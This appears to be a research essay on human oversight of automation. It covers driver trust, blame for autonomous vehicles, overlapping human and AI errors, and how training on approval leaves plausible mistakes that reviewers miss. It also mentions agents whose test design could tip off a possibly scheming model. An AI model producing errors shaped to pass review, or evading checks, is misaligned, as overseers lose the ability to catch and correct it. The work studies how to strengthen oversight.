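A warning from the car prepared drivers much better than a visible cue on the road. Nearly everyone who got a warning was ready, even for failures they could not have foreseen. The reliability display seems to work better than the takeover request, but Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because the displayed reliability began to fall much earlier and a failure followed every fall. Real monitors often raise false alarms, and drivers who had experienced many of them might respond less readily.

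Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, gave driving advice to 30 people in a simulator. The advice was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. People given more reliable advice trusted the system more but were less aware of their surroundings. With only ten people at each level, the size of the effect is uncertain. If it holds on real roads, drivers will be least prepared for the rare failures of a very reliable system, even if those failures look familiar.

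### Who gets the blame

People may not forgive a machine for failing the way a person would. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports experiments in which participants judged simulated crashes with the same causes and consequences, involving either an autonomous vehicle or a human driver. They blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less in five of six scenarios.

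This pattern sharply reversed in the sixth scenario. A follow-up experiment traced the reversal to how foreseeable the incident was to a human driver. The researchers conclude that people assign blame based on possibly mistaken beliefs about what each kind of driver can do, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard.

Designers who train a car to imitate human drivers therefore can't expect people to excuse its crashes as they would a human driver's. People may forgive a driver who brakes late because of a moment's distraction. They will probably be less forgiving if a car with cameras on every side brakes just as late, even though its policy learned to do so from such drivers.

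### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A human-like mistake may be easy to understand but still hard to catch, because the person checking may make it too. Suppose a doctor and a machine each decide whether a scan shows a tumour, and each is wrong on 10% of scans. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of scans. If they are wrong on the same scans, both are wrong on 10%, and the doctor catches none of the machine's mistakes.

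| Share of the machine's mistakes that the doctor also makes | Both wrong | Only the machine wrong | Only the doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even when their mistakes are independent, a doctor and a machine make fewer errors together only if someone can settle their disagreements. In the second row, they disagree on 18% of scans. If the doctor always overrules the machine, the final error rate is still 10%, the same as without the machine. Reaching 1% requires a way to tell who is right each time they disagree, such as a biopsy.

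This may be why researchers have found it hard to benefit from the differences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and AI on judgements needed to oversee AI systems, such as checking facts and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

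Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on a larger set of such tasks. They found considerable room for improvement, but simple ways of combining the judgements added little on average over whichever source was better. People given AI assistance corrected the AI's mistakes less often, even where their overall accuracy rose, so assistance can make people less useful as a check on the AI.

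How much human and machine errors overlap varies with the task. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors tend to go in the same direction, strongly on one set of questions and more modestly on another. Prompting the models to disagree with people or to use different information didn't reliably change this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar result from breast screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

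*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, with distorted images, one person's mistake predicts another person's response better than it predicts any model's. A machine would therefore be a better check on a person than an equally accurate second person would, provided someone could settle the disagreements. Training the machine to make human-like mistakes would remove that advantage.

### Mistakes that pass review

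Training on human approval can increase the share of mistakes that people miss. It rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones the judges are least likely to notice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research.

Suppose an agent makes obvious mistakes in 5% of its reports and plausible ones in another 5%. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the plausible ones. If training removes exactly the mistakes that reviewers catch, obvious mistakes fall to 0.5% of reports and plausible ones to 4%.

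| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an obvious mistake | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports with a plausible mistake | 5% | 4% |
| Total | 10% | 4.5% |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | 55% | 28% |

The agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but reviewers now catch only about a quarter of them and may take the shortage of visible mistakes as evidence that the work is sound. Schneier and Sanders' proposal to penalise unintelligible mistakes carries the same risk. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Training on approval would tend to produce both fluent language and citations.

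Bowkis and colleagues also argue that reviewers may miss mistakes that don't look human, because they don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might design a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could alert that model to the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer who reads only the results wouldn't notice. The paper offers arguments and examples but doesn't measure which kind of mistake reviewers miss more often.

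Some checks avoid the problem because they don't depend on what looks wrong to a person. Counting the instruments after surgery reveals a missing clamp whether a tired nurse or a robot left it behind. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) instead proposes distinguishing a model's human-like errors from its non-human ones so that the non-human ones can receive targeted correction. This could spare users the strangest mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be those a human checker is more likely to make too.

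A hospital or company can measure that overlap by giving the same cases to the person and the machine and counting how often both are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes such an audit for doctors who work with language models. The audit works only where someone can establish the right answer, and it must be repeated whenever the supplier changes the model. It has not yet been tested in a working clinic, and its authors know of no current reporting standard for clinical AI that requires the count.
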